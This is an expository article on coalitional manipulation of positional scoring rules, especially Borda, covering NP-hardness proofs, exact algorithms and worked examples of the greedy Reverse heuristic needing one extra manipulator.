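# Greedy heuristics for coalitional manipulation of positional scoring rules: worst-case guarantees and typical performance

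## What is a coalitional manipulation of a scoring rule?

In a coalitional manipulation, several voters coordinate their ballots, taking everyone else's ballots into account, to try to make a particular candidate win. A positional scoring rule gives each candidate a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. Unless only first place earns points, a ballot that gives points to the coalition's favourite also gives points to some of the other candidates. By spreading these unwanted points well, a coalition can succeed with fewer members than it would otherwise need.

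The word "manipulation" is morally neutral here. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh use it as a technical term for strategic misreporting. They add that the members of a coalition may not need to misreport, because their honest ballots may be enough to achieve the coalition's goal.

### Ballots and score vectors

Each voter ranks all m candidates without ties. A score vector (α₁, α₂, …, αₘ) gives the points a candidate receives for each position on a ballot, and its entries never increase from left to right. A candidate's score is the sum of their points from all ballots. The best-known scoring rules differ only in this vector.

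| Rule | Vector with four candidates | What a ballot does |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0, 0) | gives one point to the first-placed candidate |
| 2-approval | (1, 1, 0, 0) | gives one point to each of the top two |
| Veto | (1, 1, 1, 0) | gives one point to everyone except the last |
| Borda | (3, 2, 1, 0) | gives one point less for each step down |

k-approval gives one point to each of the top k candidates, so plurality is 1-approval and veto is (m−1)-approval. The Borda rule gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second, and so on down to 0. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) note in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules* that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule in 1770 and that Slovenia uses it in parliamentary elections. Some authors use scores from m down to 1 instead, which doesn't change the winner because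 every candidate gains one extra point per ballot.

### The coalition's problem

The manipulators want to elect one candidate, called the preferred candidate or p. Every other candidate is a rival. The other voters' ballots are fixed, and the manipulators know them in full. The manipulators may agree on any rankings, and different members may submit different ones.

Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but researchers start from it because it separates the difficulty of the manipulation itself from any difficulty that a model of uncertainty would add, according to *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*.

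The model ignores the manipulators' preferences, except that they all want p to win. The size of the coalition is either part of the input or the quantity to be found. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) instead defines the manipulators as the voters who truly prefer the challenger to the current winner, so the coalition's size depends on the electorate's preferences.

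Each manipulator may as well rank p first. Suppose a successful coalition includes a ballot with some rival first and p third. Swapping the two raises p's score by α₁−α₃, lowers the rival's score by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged. So p still wins, and the coalition can repeat the swap on every ballot where p is not already first. A similar argument works for scoring rules that elect several winners. *The Geometry of Coalition Power* (2026) uses a chain of swaps between neighbouring positions to move the coalition's favoured candidates into the top places of every coalition ballot.

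Under some voting rules, having every manipulator rank their preferred candidate p first can prevent p from winning. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recalculating the scores each time, until one candidate remains. Davies and colleagues constructed elections under this rule in which some manipulators have to rank a rival above p, because p can win only if that rival survives the first round.

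With p on top, what remains is the order of the rivals. Two quantities describe how much freedom the coalition has. A rival's lead is its score minus p's score before the manipulators vote. A rival's room is the most points it can receive from the manipulators' ballots without overtaking p. If n manipulators all rank p first, p gains nα₁ points, so

room = nα₁ − lead.

Davies and colleagues use "gap" to mean the room, while *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation* (Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia, 2010) uses it to mean the lead.

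A small Borda election from Davies and colleagues illustrates both. The candidates are p and three rivals, a, b and c. Two voters have cast the ballots c, a, b, p and b, c, a, p (first place on the left). Rival a has 2+1 = 3 points, b has 1+3 = 4, c has 3+2 = 5, and p has none.

| Rival | Score | Lead | Room with one manipulator | Room with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| b | 4 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
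| c | 5 | 5 | −2 | 1 |

A single manipulator cannot succeed, because b and c are still ahead after p receives 3 points, so their room is negative. Two manipulators raise p's score to 6. They must also give the rivals two 2s, two 1s and two 0s, a total of 6 points. The rivals have room for exactly 3+2+1 = 6, so the two ballots must fill each rival's room exactly. The ballots p, b, a, c and p, a, c, b do this. Candidate a receives 1+2, b receives 2+0, c receives 0+1, and all four candidates finish on 6.

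### When a tie counts as a win

Whether the two manipulators in this example succeed depends on whether a tie for first place counts as success. It does under the co-winner convention, but the unique-winner convention requires p to finish strictly ahead of everyone. When all scores are whole numbers, the unique-winner convention leaves each rival room for one point fewer. The rivals a, b and c then have room for 2+1+0 = 3 points in total, but two manipulators must give them 6, so two are too few. Three manipulators can succeed by voting p, a, b, c; p, b, c, a; and p, c, a, b. Each rival then gains 3 points, and p wins with 9 points against 8, 7 and 6.

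The main papers on this problem use different tie-breaking conventions. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, break ties against the manipulators, so a tie is a failure. Davies and colleagues break ties in the manipulators' favour, which they describe as traditional in much of the literature. Xia and colleagues also count a tie as success, but state that their results hold for the unique-winner version unless they say otherwise.

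Under the Borda rule, whether a tie for first place counts as success changes the size of the smallest successful coalition by at most one. If p is tied for first, one more manipulator who ranks p first breaks the tie by giving m−1 points to p and at most m−2 to any rival. Errors of one manipulator matter in the study of Borda heuristics, so coalition sizes from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable. Under veto the difference can be larger, because first and second place are worth the same.

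### Deciding, minimising and weighing

The manipulators' task comes in three versions, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

The decision problem is to determine whether a coalition of n manipulators, where n is given, can cast ballots that make p win.

In the second version, the goal is to find n*, the smallest number of manipulators who can make p win. This number exists for every scoring rule with α₁ larger than αₘ, and Zuckerman and colleagues give a simple bound on it. Suppose the manipulators all rank p first and take turns putting each rival last. In each round of m−1 ballots, every rival comes last once, so p gains at least α₁−αₘ on each of them. If N other voters have cast ballots, no rival can lead p by more than N(α₁−αₘ). After N+1 rounds, or (N+1)(m−1) ballots, p is therefore the sole winner.

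For the two ballots of the example the bound is nine. The true values depend heavily on the rule.

| Rule | n* if a tie is a success | n* if a tie is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 2 |
| Borda | 2 | 3 |
| Veto | 6 | 9 |

The plurality and veto figures are easy to compute. Under plurality, each manipulator adds a point only to p, so the largest lead any rival has over p determines how many manipulators are needed. Under veto, each manipulator can withhold a point from one rival, so the total is the sum of the numbers needed against each rival. A Borda ballot affects all the rivals at once and by different amounts, and no comparable formula exists.

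Anyone who can solve the decision problem can also find n* by trying coalitions of one, two, three and so on until one succeeds. The bound keeps the number of trials modest. Under a scoring rule, a successful coalition stays successful when another manipulator joins and ranks p first, so every coalition larger than n* can also succeed. This isn't true of all voting rules. Zuckerman and colleagues give an example under Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their wins and losses in head-to-head majority contests. In their example, p wins with six voters but loses when a seventh joins, whatever ballot the seventh casts.

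In the weighted version, each voter has a weight, and a ballot of weight w counts as w identical ballots, as in shareholder votes. The problem is to decide, given the manipulators' weights, whether they can make p win. The answer depends on how the weight is divided among the manipulators as well as on the total. In the four-candidate example, two manipulators of weight one can lift p into a tie for first place, but only by casting different ballots. One manipulator of weight two cannot do this, because the candidate ranked second on that ballot receives 4 points, and no rival can gain more than 3 without overtaking p.

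### Why the difficulty of manipulation matters

A voter can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three voters hold a plurality election with candidates x, y and z, and ties are broken alphabetically. One voter ranks x first, another ranks y first, and the third prefers z to y and y to x. If the third voter votes honestly, the candidates tie and x wins, which is the outcome this voter likes least. By ranking y first instead, the third voter gets y elected.

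Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out such situations. In Conitzer and Walsh's version, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that any rule that always elects a single winner from three or more candidates and accepts any preferences has at least one of three defects: one fixed voter always gets his or her first choice, some candidate can never win, or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. Since the first two are unacceptable in most elections, the third is unavoidable in those elections.

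Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to regret this. Well-informed voters end up with more effective ballots than others, and voters put effort into strategy that they could have used elsewhere. Economists looked for ways around the problem through payments between voters and restrictions on the preferences that voters may hold. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed another, which is that a voter who could gain from a false ballot still has to find it, and the opportunity is worth little if the search takes too long. They gave a voting rule, based on a tie-breaking method from chess tournaments, for which the search is too long even for a single manipulator. They also proved that a lone manipulator can find the right ballot quickly under Borda and plurality, so computational difficulty could protect a Borda election only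 against coalitions.

Bartholdi and colleagues used a standard from computer science to make "too long" precise. An algorithm counts as efficient if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible ballot fails this test. With ten candidates and p in first place, each manipulator can order the other nine in 362,880 ways, and each added candidate multiplies that number.

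The decision problem for coalitions is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers anyone can check efficiently. Given the coalition's ballots, checking a "yes" means adding up points. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Whether one can exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open at the end of November 2026 according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Most researchers treat NP-hardness as strong evidence that no efficient exact method is available.

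But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every efficient algorithm must fail on some elections, but the proof doesn't show how common those elections are. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They conceded that effective heuristics would make their idea less important in practice, and said it would be very interesting to find some. They also pointed out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same limitation, since it shows that manipulable elections exist but not how many there are.

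A heuristic here is an efficient procedure that builds the manipulators' ballots by a rule of thumb, with no guarantee of finding the best ones. It reports success only when it has found winning ballots, but it may report failure even when a coalition of the same size could have won with different ballots. Zuckerman and colleagues call the range of cases in which this can happen the window of error.

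For the smallest-coalition problem, the natural measure of such a mistake is the number of extra manipulators the heuristic uses beyond n*. An additive guarantee is a proof that this number never exceeds a stated limit, however large n* is. Zuckerman and colleagues proved a limit of one for a greedy heuristic under the Borda rule. For maximin, a rule based on each candidate's worst head-to-head result, they could prove only a multiplicative guarantee, that the heuristic uses at most twice the smallest number. If the smallest coalition has 100 members, the Borda guarantee allows up to 101 manipulators and the maximin guarantee up to 200.

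Both kinds of guarantee hold for every possible election, including contrived ones, so they don't show how often a heuristic falls short in typical elections. A heuristic guaranteed to need at most one extra manipulator might need that manipulator in half of all elections or in one in a million. Researchers usually measure typical performance by generating elections at random and counting how often the heuristic finds a coalition of size n*.

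## Why not compute the smallest coalition exactly?

Finding n* under the Borda rule is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. In 2010 the hardness was still a conjecture, and Xia and colleagues singled out Borda as the one prominent voting rule for which the question was open. In 2011, *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues) and *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard* (Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger) independently proved that the decision problem is NP-complete, even for a coalition of two.

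### Turning a number puzzle into an election

Both proofs start from the same problem, which Davies and colleagues call Permutation Sum. The input is q whole numbers X₁, …, X_q, called the targets, that add up to q(q+1). The problem is to decide whether there are two permutations σ and π of the numbers 1 to q such that σ(i) + π(i) = Xᵢ for every i.

For the targets 3, 4, 5 the answer is yes, because (1,3,2) and (2,1,3) add up to (3,4,5). For 2, 2, 8, 8 the answer is no, because each sum of 2 needs a 1 from both permutations, and each permutation contains only one 1. Longer lists can fail for much less obvious reasons. Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra proved in 2004 that Permutation Sum is NP-complete.

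Davies and colleagues turn any list of targets into a Borda election that two manipulators can win exactly when the two permutations exist. An efficient method for the manipulators' problem would therefore also solve Permutation Sum, so the manipulators' problem is NP-hard too.

The election has one rival for each target, with room equal to that target, plus one rival with no room and one with plenty. For the targets 3, 4 and 5, the six candidates are p, the target rivals a, b and c, the rival d with no room, and the rival e with plenty.

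| Candidate | Score before | Room | First manipulator gives | Second manipulator gives | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 140 | – | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| a | 147 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 150 |
| b | 146 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 150 |
| c | 145 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 150 |
| d | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| e | 112 | 38 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

Rival d leads p by 10 points, which is the most that two ballots can give p, so both manipulators must rank p first and d last. That leaves the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 on each ballot for a, b, c and e, or 20 points in total. Rival e can take at most 8 of them, so a, b and c receive at least 12. They have room for only 3+4+5 = 12, so e must take both 4s, and each ballot gives a, b and c a permutation of the scores 1, 2 and 3.

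The rivals' total room equals the number of points they must receive, so if a received fewer than 3 points, b or c would receive more than its room and overtake p. Each rival's two scores must therefore add up exactly to its target, which means that any winning pair of ballots solves the puzzle. This is why Permutation Sum requires the targets to add up to q(q+1), the total of two permutations of 1 to q.

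The proof also needs ballots that produce the starting scores. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates a, e, p, b, c, d and another ranks them d, c, b, p, a, e. Together they give a 6 points, e 4 points and everyone else 5, so a gains one point on p. Seven such pairs for a, six similar pairs for b, five for c and ten for d give the scores in the table, using 56 voters in total. The number of voters stays manageable for longer lists because no rival's lead exceeds 2(q+2).

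### How few voters are enough

Betzler and colleagues use the same idea but need only three voters besides the two manipulators. They add many dummy candidates to fill up the ballots so that three ballots can produce the right scores. Their result also holds for any larger number of other voters and under the unique-winner convention. The problem therefore remains computationally hard for small electorates when there are many candidates.

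Two manipulators can always succeed against two other voters if ties count as success. In *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*, Shen, Tang and Deng (2020) have each manipulator reverse a different voter's ballot and then move p to the top. A ballot and its reversal together give every candidate m−1 points, so all candidates would be tied before p moves up. Moving p up can only raise p's score and lower its rivals' scores.

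Shen and colleagues then gave one of the two voters a weight w. The method still works for w up to 1, but the problem is NP-hard for any fixed w above 1. They conjecture that Borda manipulation by several voters is hard exactly when the manipulators' total weight is less than the other voters' total weight.

For coalitions of a fixed size above two, Betzler and colleagues could show only that their argument would extend if the corresponding puzzle with three or more permutations were NP-hard. Yu believed he had a proof of this, but he died in 2002 without publishing it.

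### What the hard elections look like

The proof that Permutation Sum is hard starts from the problem of dividing a collection of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. Betzler and colleagues followed the chain of translations from that problem to see what elections it produces. For six numbers between 10 and 20 that should form two groups, their formulas give an election with 240 rivals, before dummy candidates are added. Of these rivals, 160 have the same room and another 74 share a second value, so only six encode the original numbers. They conclude that such elections do not resemble realistic ones, although this does not show that realistic elections are easy.

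They also found that the proof depends on a counting bound holding with equality. Two ballots must give any j rivals at least j(j−1) points in total, because the manipulators can do no better than rank these rivals in the last j places on both ballots. If some j rivals have less total room than that, two manipulators cannot succeed. In the six-candidate election above, the four rivals with the least room have room for exactly 4·3 = 12 points, so the bound holds with equality. Hard elections need such an equality for a large group of rivals, while almost all smaller groups have some room to spare.

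The difficulty disappears when the rivals have more room. Betzler and colleagues proved that two manipulators can always succeed if, for every j, the j rivals with the least room together have room for at least 1.5·j(j−1) points. Only elections between the two conditions remain in doubt. Betzler and colleagues asked what share of the elections used in experiments falls in this gap, and whether the gap could be narrowed.

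### An artificial rule, and weighted votes

Before the Borda proofs, Xia and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete with two manipulators for a scoring rule they designed for the proof. With 33 candidates, for example, the rule's score vector consists of one 20, four 19s, four 18s, eight 14s, eight 6s, four 2s and four 1s.

Their proof uses a more general puzzle, in which two lists of arbitrary numbers replace the two permutations. Extra rivals have just enough room for all the small scores that are not in the lists, so the rivals that represent the targets have to share the remaining numbers. This works because the vector contains many repeated scores. A Borda ballot contains each score only once, so the later proofs had to rely on the hardness of the restricted puzzle with the numbers 1 to q, which is much more difficult to prove.

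Weighted votes make the problem hard with far fewer candidates, and three are enough under Borda. Suppose two voters of weight 5 cast the ballots a, b, p and b, a, p, so a and b have 15 points each and p has none. The manipulators' weights total 10. If they all rank p first, p finishes with 20 points, and each rival can gain at most 5 points without overtaking p. Each manipulator gives its weight in points to the rival it ranks second. The coalition can therefore make p a co-winner only if its weights can be divided into two groups that each total 5.

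Manipulators with weights 2, 3 and 5 can be split into two groups of equal total weight, but manipulators with weights 2, 2 and 6 cannot. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is an NP-complete problem called Partition. According to *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* (2017), the weighted problem is NP-hard with three or more candidates for every scoring rule, including Borda, except those equivalent to plurality.

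### Cases with an efficient exact method

A single manipulator with an unweighted vote gives each rival just one score. Giving the larger scores to the rivals that can gain more points without beating the preferred candidate produces a winning ballot whenever one exists, which is why Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick could prove this case solvable in polynomial time. With two manipulators, each rival receives a pair of scores, and the hardness proof encodes Permutation Sum in the choice of these pairs.

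Unweighted coalitions of any size are also tractable if the number of candidates is fixed. Manipulators with equal weights are interchangeable, so we only need to decide how many of them cast each possible ballot. This is an integer programme, a system of linear conditions on whole-number unknowns. Lenstra's 1983 algorithm solves such programmes efficiently when the number of unknowns is fixed. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (2017) reports the same pattern for related ways of influencing elections with few candidates, where typically the unweighted problems are tractable in this sense and the weighted ones are NP-hard.

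But the "efficient" programme can be very large, because it has an unknown for each possible ballot with p on top, or 362,880 of them with ten candidates. *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems* (Yang and Guo, 2013) reduces this number by counting only how many manipulators put each rival in each position. With ten candidates, there are nine rivals and nine positions, so 81 unknowns are enough. An efficient procedure then turns the counts into ballots.

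Some scoring rules have an efficient exact method however many candidates there are. Xia and colleagues proved this for k-approval, where a greedy method gives exact answers. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2016) proves it for every scoring rule whose number of distinct scores stays below a fixed limit as the number of candidates grows. This result covers every scoring rule known at the time to have an efficient exact method.

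A greedy method fails for some of these rules. In an example from Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, last place is worth 0 points, second-last place 1 point and every other place 3 points. Three rivals lead p by 4, 3 and 3 points, and there are two manipulators. The only successful plan is to put the rival with the 4-point lead second-last on both ballots, so that p gains 2 points on it each time, and to put each of the others last once. Putting the rival with the largest lead last, which seems the natural greedy choice, therefore fails.

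Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's algorithm avoids such mistakes by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. It processes the rivals one at a time and records which combinations of scores they could have used up so far. Each combination lists only how many copies of each score are gone, not which rival received them. The table of combinations stays manageable when the number of distinct scores is fixed, but under Borda every additional candidate adds another distinct score, so the table can grow exponentially.

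### Scoring rules that nobody has classified

Many scoring rules lie between those with few distinct scores and Borda. Their vectors contain more distinct scores as candidates are added, and the results of Hemaspaandra and Schnoor do not settle their complexity. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor consider it extremely unlikely that the manipulation problems for these rules are all NP-complete. If the scores are small and their number grows slowly enough, the same algorithm runs in only slightly more than polynomial time, so if one of these problems were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have a similarly fast algorithm. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor therefore conjecture that for some scoring rules the problem is neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-complete, and they left a full classification as their main open question.

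In the closely related possible-winner problem, voters have submitted incomplete rankings, and the question is whether some way of completing them makes p win. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) summarises the complete classification for pure scoring rules, whose vectors grow by one inserted score for each added candidate. The problem is easy for plurality and veto and NP-complete for all others. Coalitional manipulation is the special case in which some ballots are complete and the rest are blank. Blank ballots leave fewer ways to encode a hard problem, so a rule such as 2-approval can be hard for possible winners but easy for coalitional manipulation.

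Later work has also looked for easy cases of Borda manipulation. An election is single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered in a line, such as from left to right, so that every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Yang and Guo found an efficient algorithm for two manipulators in such elections. However, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that with weighted votes, Borda manipulation remains NP-complete even in single-peaked elections, whereas veto manipulation becomes easy. According to Davies and colleagues, Gustav Nordh conjectured that Borda manipulation is easy when no two rivals have the same room.

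### Exact solving in practice

An exact algorithm can still be run on an NP-hard problem, but it may not finish in a reasonable time. For two manipulators, Yang and Guo gave one that takes roughly 8^r steps with r rivals, even if the votes are weighted. Betzler and colleagues had asked whether anything faster than r! steps was possible. If we ignore smaller factors, 8^r is below r! only from 20 rivals on, where it already exceeds 10^18, so the bound is mainly of theoretical interest.

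General-purpose software does much better on random elections. Davies and colleagues expressed the search for the smallest coalition as a constraint satisfaction problem, a set of unknowns whose values must meet given conditions, and ran the Gecode solver on it. The elections had 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 voters. When every ballot was drawn independently and uniformly from all rankings, the solver found n* within an hour in 32,502 of 32,679 elections, or 99.5 percent. In a second set, drawn from a model that makes ballots resemble one another, it failed in only one of 31,530 elections.

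The solved elections include 5,942 with 128 candidates from the first set alone. Their smallest coalitions had about nine members on average, and no method that had to search a large part of the possible ballots could have finished in an hour. However, the solver is not guaranteed to solve a new election in that time, and it failed to do so for 177 elections in the first set. These failures are not a random sample and may well include some of the hardest elections. Because their n* is unknown, Davies and colleagues had to leave them out when measuring how often heuristics find the smallest coalition.

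## How does the ballot-by-ballot greedy procedure work, and how does it fail?

Since no exact method is sure to finish in a reasonable time, a coalition may prefer a fast procedure that sometimes uses one more manipulator than necessary. The best known is Reverse, which sets the manipulators' ballots one at a time. Each ballot ranks p first and then the rivals from lowest to highest current score, so the strongest rival gets the fewest points. The current scores include points from the manipulators' earlier ballots.

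### The procedure

To find a coalition size, Reverse starts without any manipulators and repeats three steps:

1. If p is winning, stop. The number of ballots added so far is the answer.
2. Sort the rivals by current score and write a ballot with p on top, followed by the rivals from the lowest score to the highest. The order of tied rivals is arbitrary.
3. Add the points from this ballot to everyone's score and go back to step 1.

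Sorting the rivals takes roughly m log m comparisons, so n ballots take about n·m log m. Under Borda, the procedure needs at most n* + 1 ballots, and n* is at most (N+1)(m−1) with N other voters, so the number of ballots stays manageable. With 128 candidates and a coalition of nine, the procedure only has to sort 127 rivals nine times and add up points.

Zuckerman and colleagues originally stated the procedure for a coalition of a given size and searched for the smallest coalition by rerunning it for each size. If the votes are unweighted, one run is enough, because the procedure produces the same first five ballots whether the coalition has five members or fifty. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation*, wrote the procedure as one loop that adds ballots until p wins and called it Reverse.

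### From one manipulator to many

The idea comes from Bartholdi and colleagues' algorithm for a single manipulator, which puts p on top and fills the remaining positions from the top down. In each position, it places any remaining rival that can go there without overtaking p. If there is none, it reports that p cannot win.

This algorithm finds a winning ballot whenever one exists. Suppose it gets stuck because every unplaced rival would overtake p in the next free position, although some other ballot makes p win. Let u be the unplaced rival that the winning ballot ranks highest. All the other unplaced rivals are below u on that ballot, so u's position there is at least as high as the next free position and gives u at least as many points. Since u doesn't overtake p with those points, it wouldn't overtake p in the free position either, which contradicts the assumption that the algorithm was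 stuck.

Reverse gives the next position to the rival with the lowest score. If any rival can safely take that position, the lowest-scoring one can, so Reverse is also exact when one manipulator is enough.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, extended the procedure to coalitions, for any scoring rule and with weighted votes. They described each step as choosing the next manipulator's ballot to make the highest resulting rival score as low as possible, then the second highest, and so on. Ranking the rivals from lowest current score to highest achieves this, because if a ballot places a stronger rival above a weaker one, swapping them cannot raise the higher of their two totals. They also analysed how often the procedure errs on random elections with a fixed number of candidates. Zuckerman and colleagues then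 proved that under Borda the procedure needs at most one extra manipulator, for any number of candidates.

Each ballot that Reverse adds is thus the best possible if no manipulator votes after it, but a different ballot may leave later manipulators in a better position.

### Two good ballots that make a bad pair

In the four-candidate election from the first section, rivals a, b and c start with 3, 4 and 5 points, and p has none. Two manipulators can bring all four candidates to 6 points with the ballots p, b, a, c and p, a, c, b. Davies and colleagues used this election to show that Reverse can need a third manipulator.

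| Ballots added | Score of p | a, b, c under Reverse | a, b, c with the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 6, 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7, 6, 5 | 6, 6, 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7, 7, 7 | not needed |

Reverse's first ballot is p, a, b, c. It gives 2 points to a, 1 to b and 0 to c, which puts all three rivals on 5. The second ballot must also give the rivals 2, 1 and 0 points, so however Reverse orders them, one reaches 7 while p has only 6. The third ballot reverses the second ballot's order of the rivals, which ties them at 7, and p wins with 9.

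The best pair begins with a ballot that looks worse. After p, b, a, c, the strongest rival has 6 points instead of 5. But the three rivals now have consecutive scores, so the 2, 1 and 0 points from the second ballot bring them level. The two ballots also work in the opposite order, with a, b and c on 5, 4 and 6 after the first. Reverse would choose neither as its first ballot, because p, a, b, c keeps the highest rival score at 5.

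This is a failure only if a tie for first place counts as success. If p must finish strictly ahead, two manipulators cannot succeed, so Reverse's three ballots are optimal.

### Levelling the rivals too early

Any Borda ballot with p on top spreads rivals with equal scores over a range of m−2 points. A later ballot can even out these differences, but those created by the last ballot remain. The coalition therefore wants the rivals to be level after the last ballot, but Reverse can level them one ballot too soon, and the last ballot then spreads them out again.

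If the rivals start with equal scores, Reverse alternates between some order of the rivals and its reverse. Each pair of ballots gives every rival a total of m−2 points. With an even number of manipulators, all rivals finish with equal scores, and no other ballots could make the highest score among them lower. In an example from the 2010 paper by Davies and colleagues, four rivals have 10 points each and p has none. The first ballot brings the rivals to 13, 12, 11 and 10, the second to 13 each, the third to 16, 15, 14 and 13, and the fourth to 16 each, which equals p's score. Four manipulators are the minimum, because three would leave the rivals with more points on average than p.

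With an odd number of manipulators, there is no later ballot to even out the last one. Suppose three manipulators face three tied rivals. After Reverse's third ballot, one rival has gained 4 points, another 3 and the last 2. With the three rotated ballots from the first section, each rival would gain 3.

Reverse can also fail when its first ballot doesn't level the rivals exactly. *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in Scoring Rules*, by Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, gives a six-candidate example in which the rivals start with 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 points and p with none. The first ballot takes the rivals to 9, 9, 8, 7 and 7. The second must give 4 points to one of them, which brings that rival to at least 11, while p has only 10. Two better-coordinated ballots would leave all six candidates on 10.

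### An infinite family of failures

The four-candidate election is the smallest in a family that Davies and colleagues constructed in the 2010 paper. For any even number of candidates m above 2, p starts with no points and the m−1 rivals start with m/2+1, m/2+2, and so on up to m/2+(m−1). Two voters can produce these scores.

Number the rivals from 1, the weakest, to m−1, the strongest. Reverse's first ballot gives rival i exactly m−1−i points, so every rival reaches

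m/2 + i + (m−1−i) = 3m/2 − 1.

The second ballot gives m−2 points to one of them, which takes it to 5m/2−3. By then p has 2m−2 points, so it is still behind by

(5m/2 − 3) − (2m − 2) = m/2 − 1.

The deficit is one point with four candidates and nine points with twenty. The third ballot brings every rival to 5m/2−3 points, and p wins by m/2.

Yet two manipulators can always make p a co-winner. One ranks p first, then the odd-numbered rivals in increasing order, then the even-numbered ones. The other also ranks p first but puts the even-numbered rivals ahead of the odd-numbered ones. With six candidates, the rivals start with 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, and the ballots are p, 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and p, 2, 4, 1, 3, 5.

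| Rival | Score before | First ballot gives | Second ballot gives | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The preferred candidate also finishes on 10. In general, this pair brings all candidates to 2m−2 points.

Davies and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the order in which Reverse assigns scores. It assigns all the small scores on the first ballot before it assigns the largest score for a rival on the second. Largest Fit, a greedy procedure that assigns the large scores from all the ballots before any of the small ones, finds two winning ballots for every election in the family.

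The deficit of m/2−1 points grows with the number of candidates, but the gap between two rivals' scores cannot grow indefinitely. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that once two rivals are within α₂ points of each other, they remain so under Reverse if no ballot has a weight above one. The next manipulator ranks the lower-scoring rival above the other, so the existing lead cannot grow. The lower-scoring rival may overtake the other, but by no more than α₂ points, the most that a rival can gain from one ballot. Under Borda, α₂ is m−2, and the second ballot in the family above creates a spread of exactly this size.

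### Failures that don't depend on ties

The family has the same weakness as the four-candidate example. Two manipulators can only achieve a tie, because they must give every rival exactly as many points as it has room for, so Reverse's three ballots are optimal under the unique-winner convention.

Zuckerman and colleagues count ties as failures, so they needed a different example. Their election has seven candidates and five other voters. Five strong rivals have between 18 and 22 points, p has 5, and a sixth rival has none. Reverse always ranks the sixth rival directly below p, so the strong rivals receive 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from each ballot.

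| Ballots added | Score of p | Strong rivals under Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 |
| 1 | 11 | 22, 22, 22, 22, 22 |
| 2 | 17 | 22, 23, 24, 25, 26 |
| 3 | 23 | 26, 26, 26, 26, 26 |
| 4 | 29 | 26, 27, 28, 29, 30 |
| 5 | 35 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |

After four ballots, the strong rivals have 28 points on average and p has 29, but one rival has 30, so Reverse needs a fifth manipulator. Four would be enough with better ballots, even if the first two stayed as Reverse chose them. If the third manipulator gives the strong rivals 3, 4, 0, 1 and 2 points, they have 25, 27, 24, 26 and 28. The fourth then gives them 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0, which brings them all to 28, and p wins outright.

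Reverse can also fail when p could have won by a wide margin. Keller and colleagues considered three manipulators and a large number of rivals who start with equal scores. With 30 rivals, one of them gains 58 points in total from Reverse's three ballots. They also describe another way to distribute the same scores, in which no rival gains more than 48. If the rivals' lead over p is just large enough for Reverse to fail, p could have won by about ten points. In general, this margin is about a third of the number of rivals.

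They use this to criticise measuring error by the number of extra manipulators. One more manipulator can give p many points relative to its rivals, and a real coalition may have nobody to add. For a coalition of fixed size, they propose measuring how far the strongest rival finishes ahead of or behind p. By this measure, Reverse's error can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, even though it never needs more than one extra ballot.

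### Weighted ballots

Reverse needs only a small change for weighted votes. A manipulator of weight w adds wα₁ points to p's score and w times the usual points to each rival's, and the next manipulator sorts the rivals by the new totals. The procedure goes through the coalition's given list of weights and then reports whether p wins.

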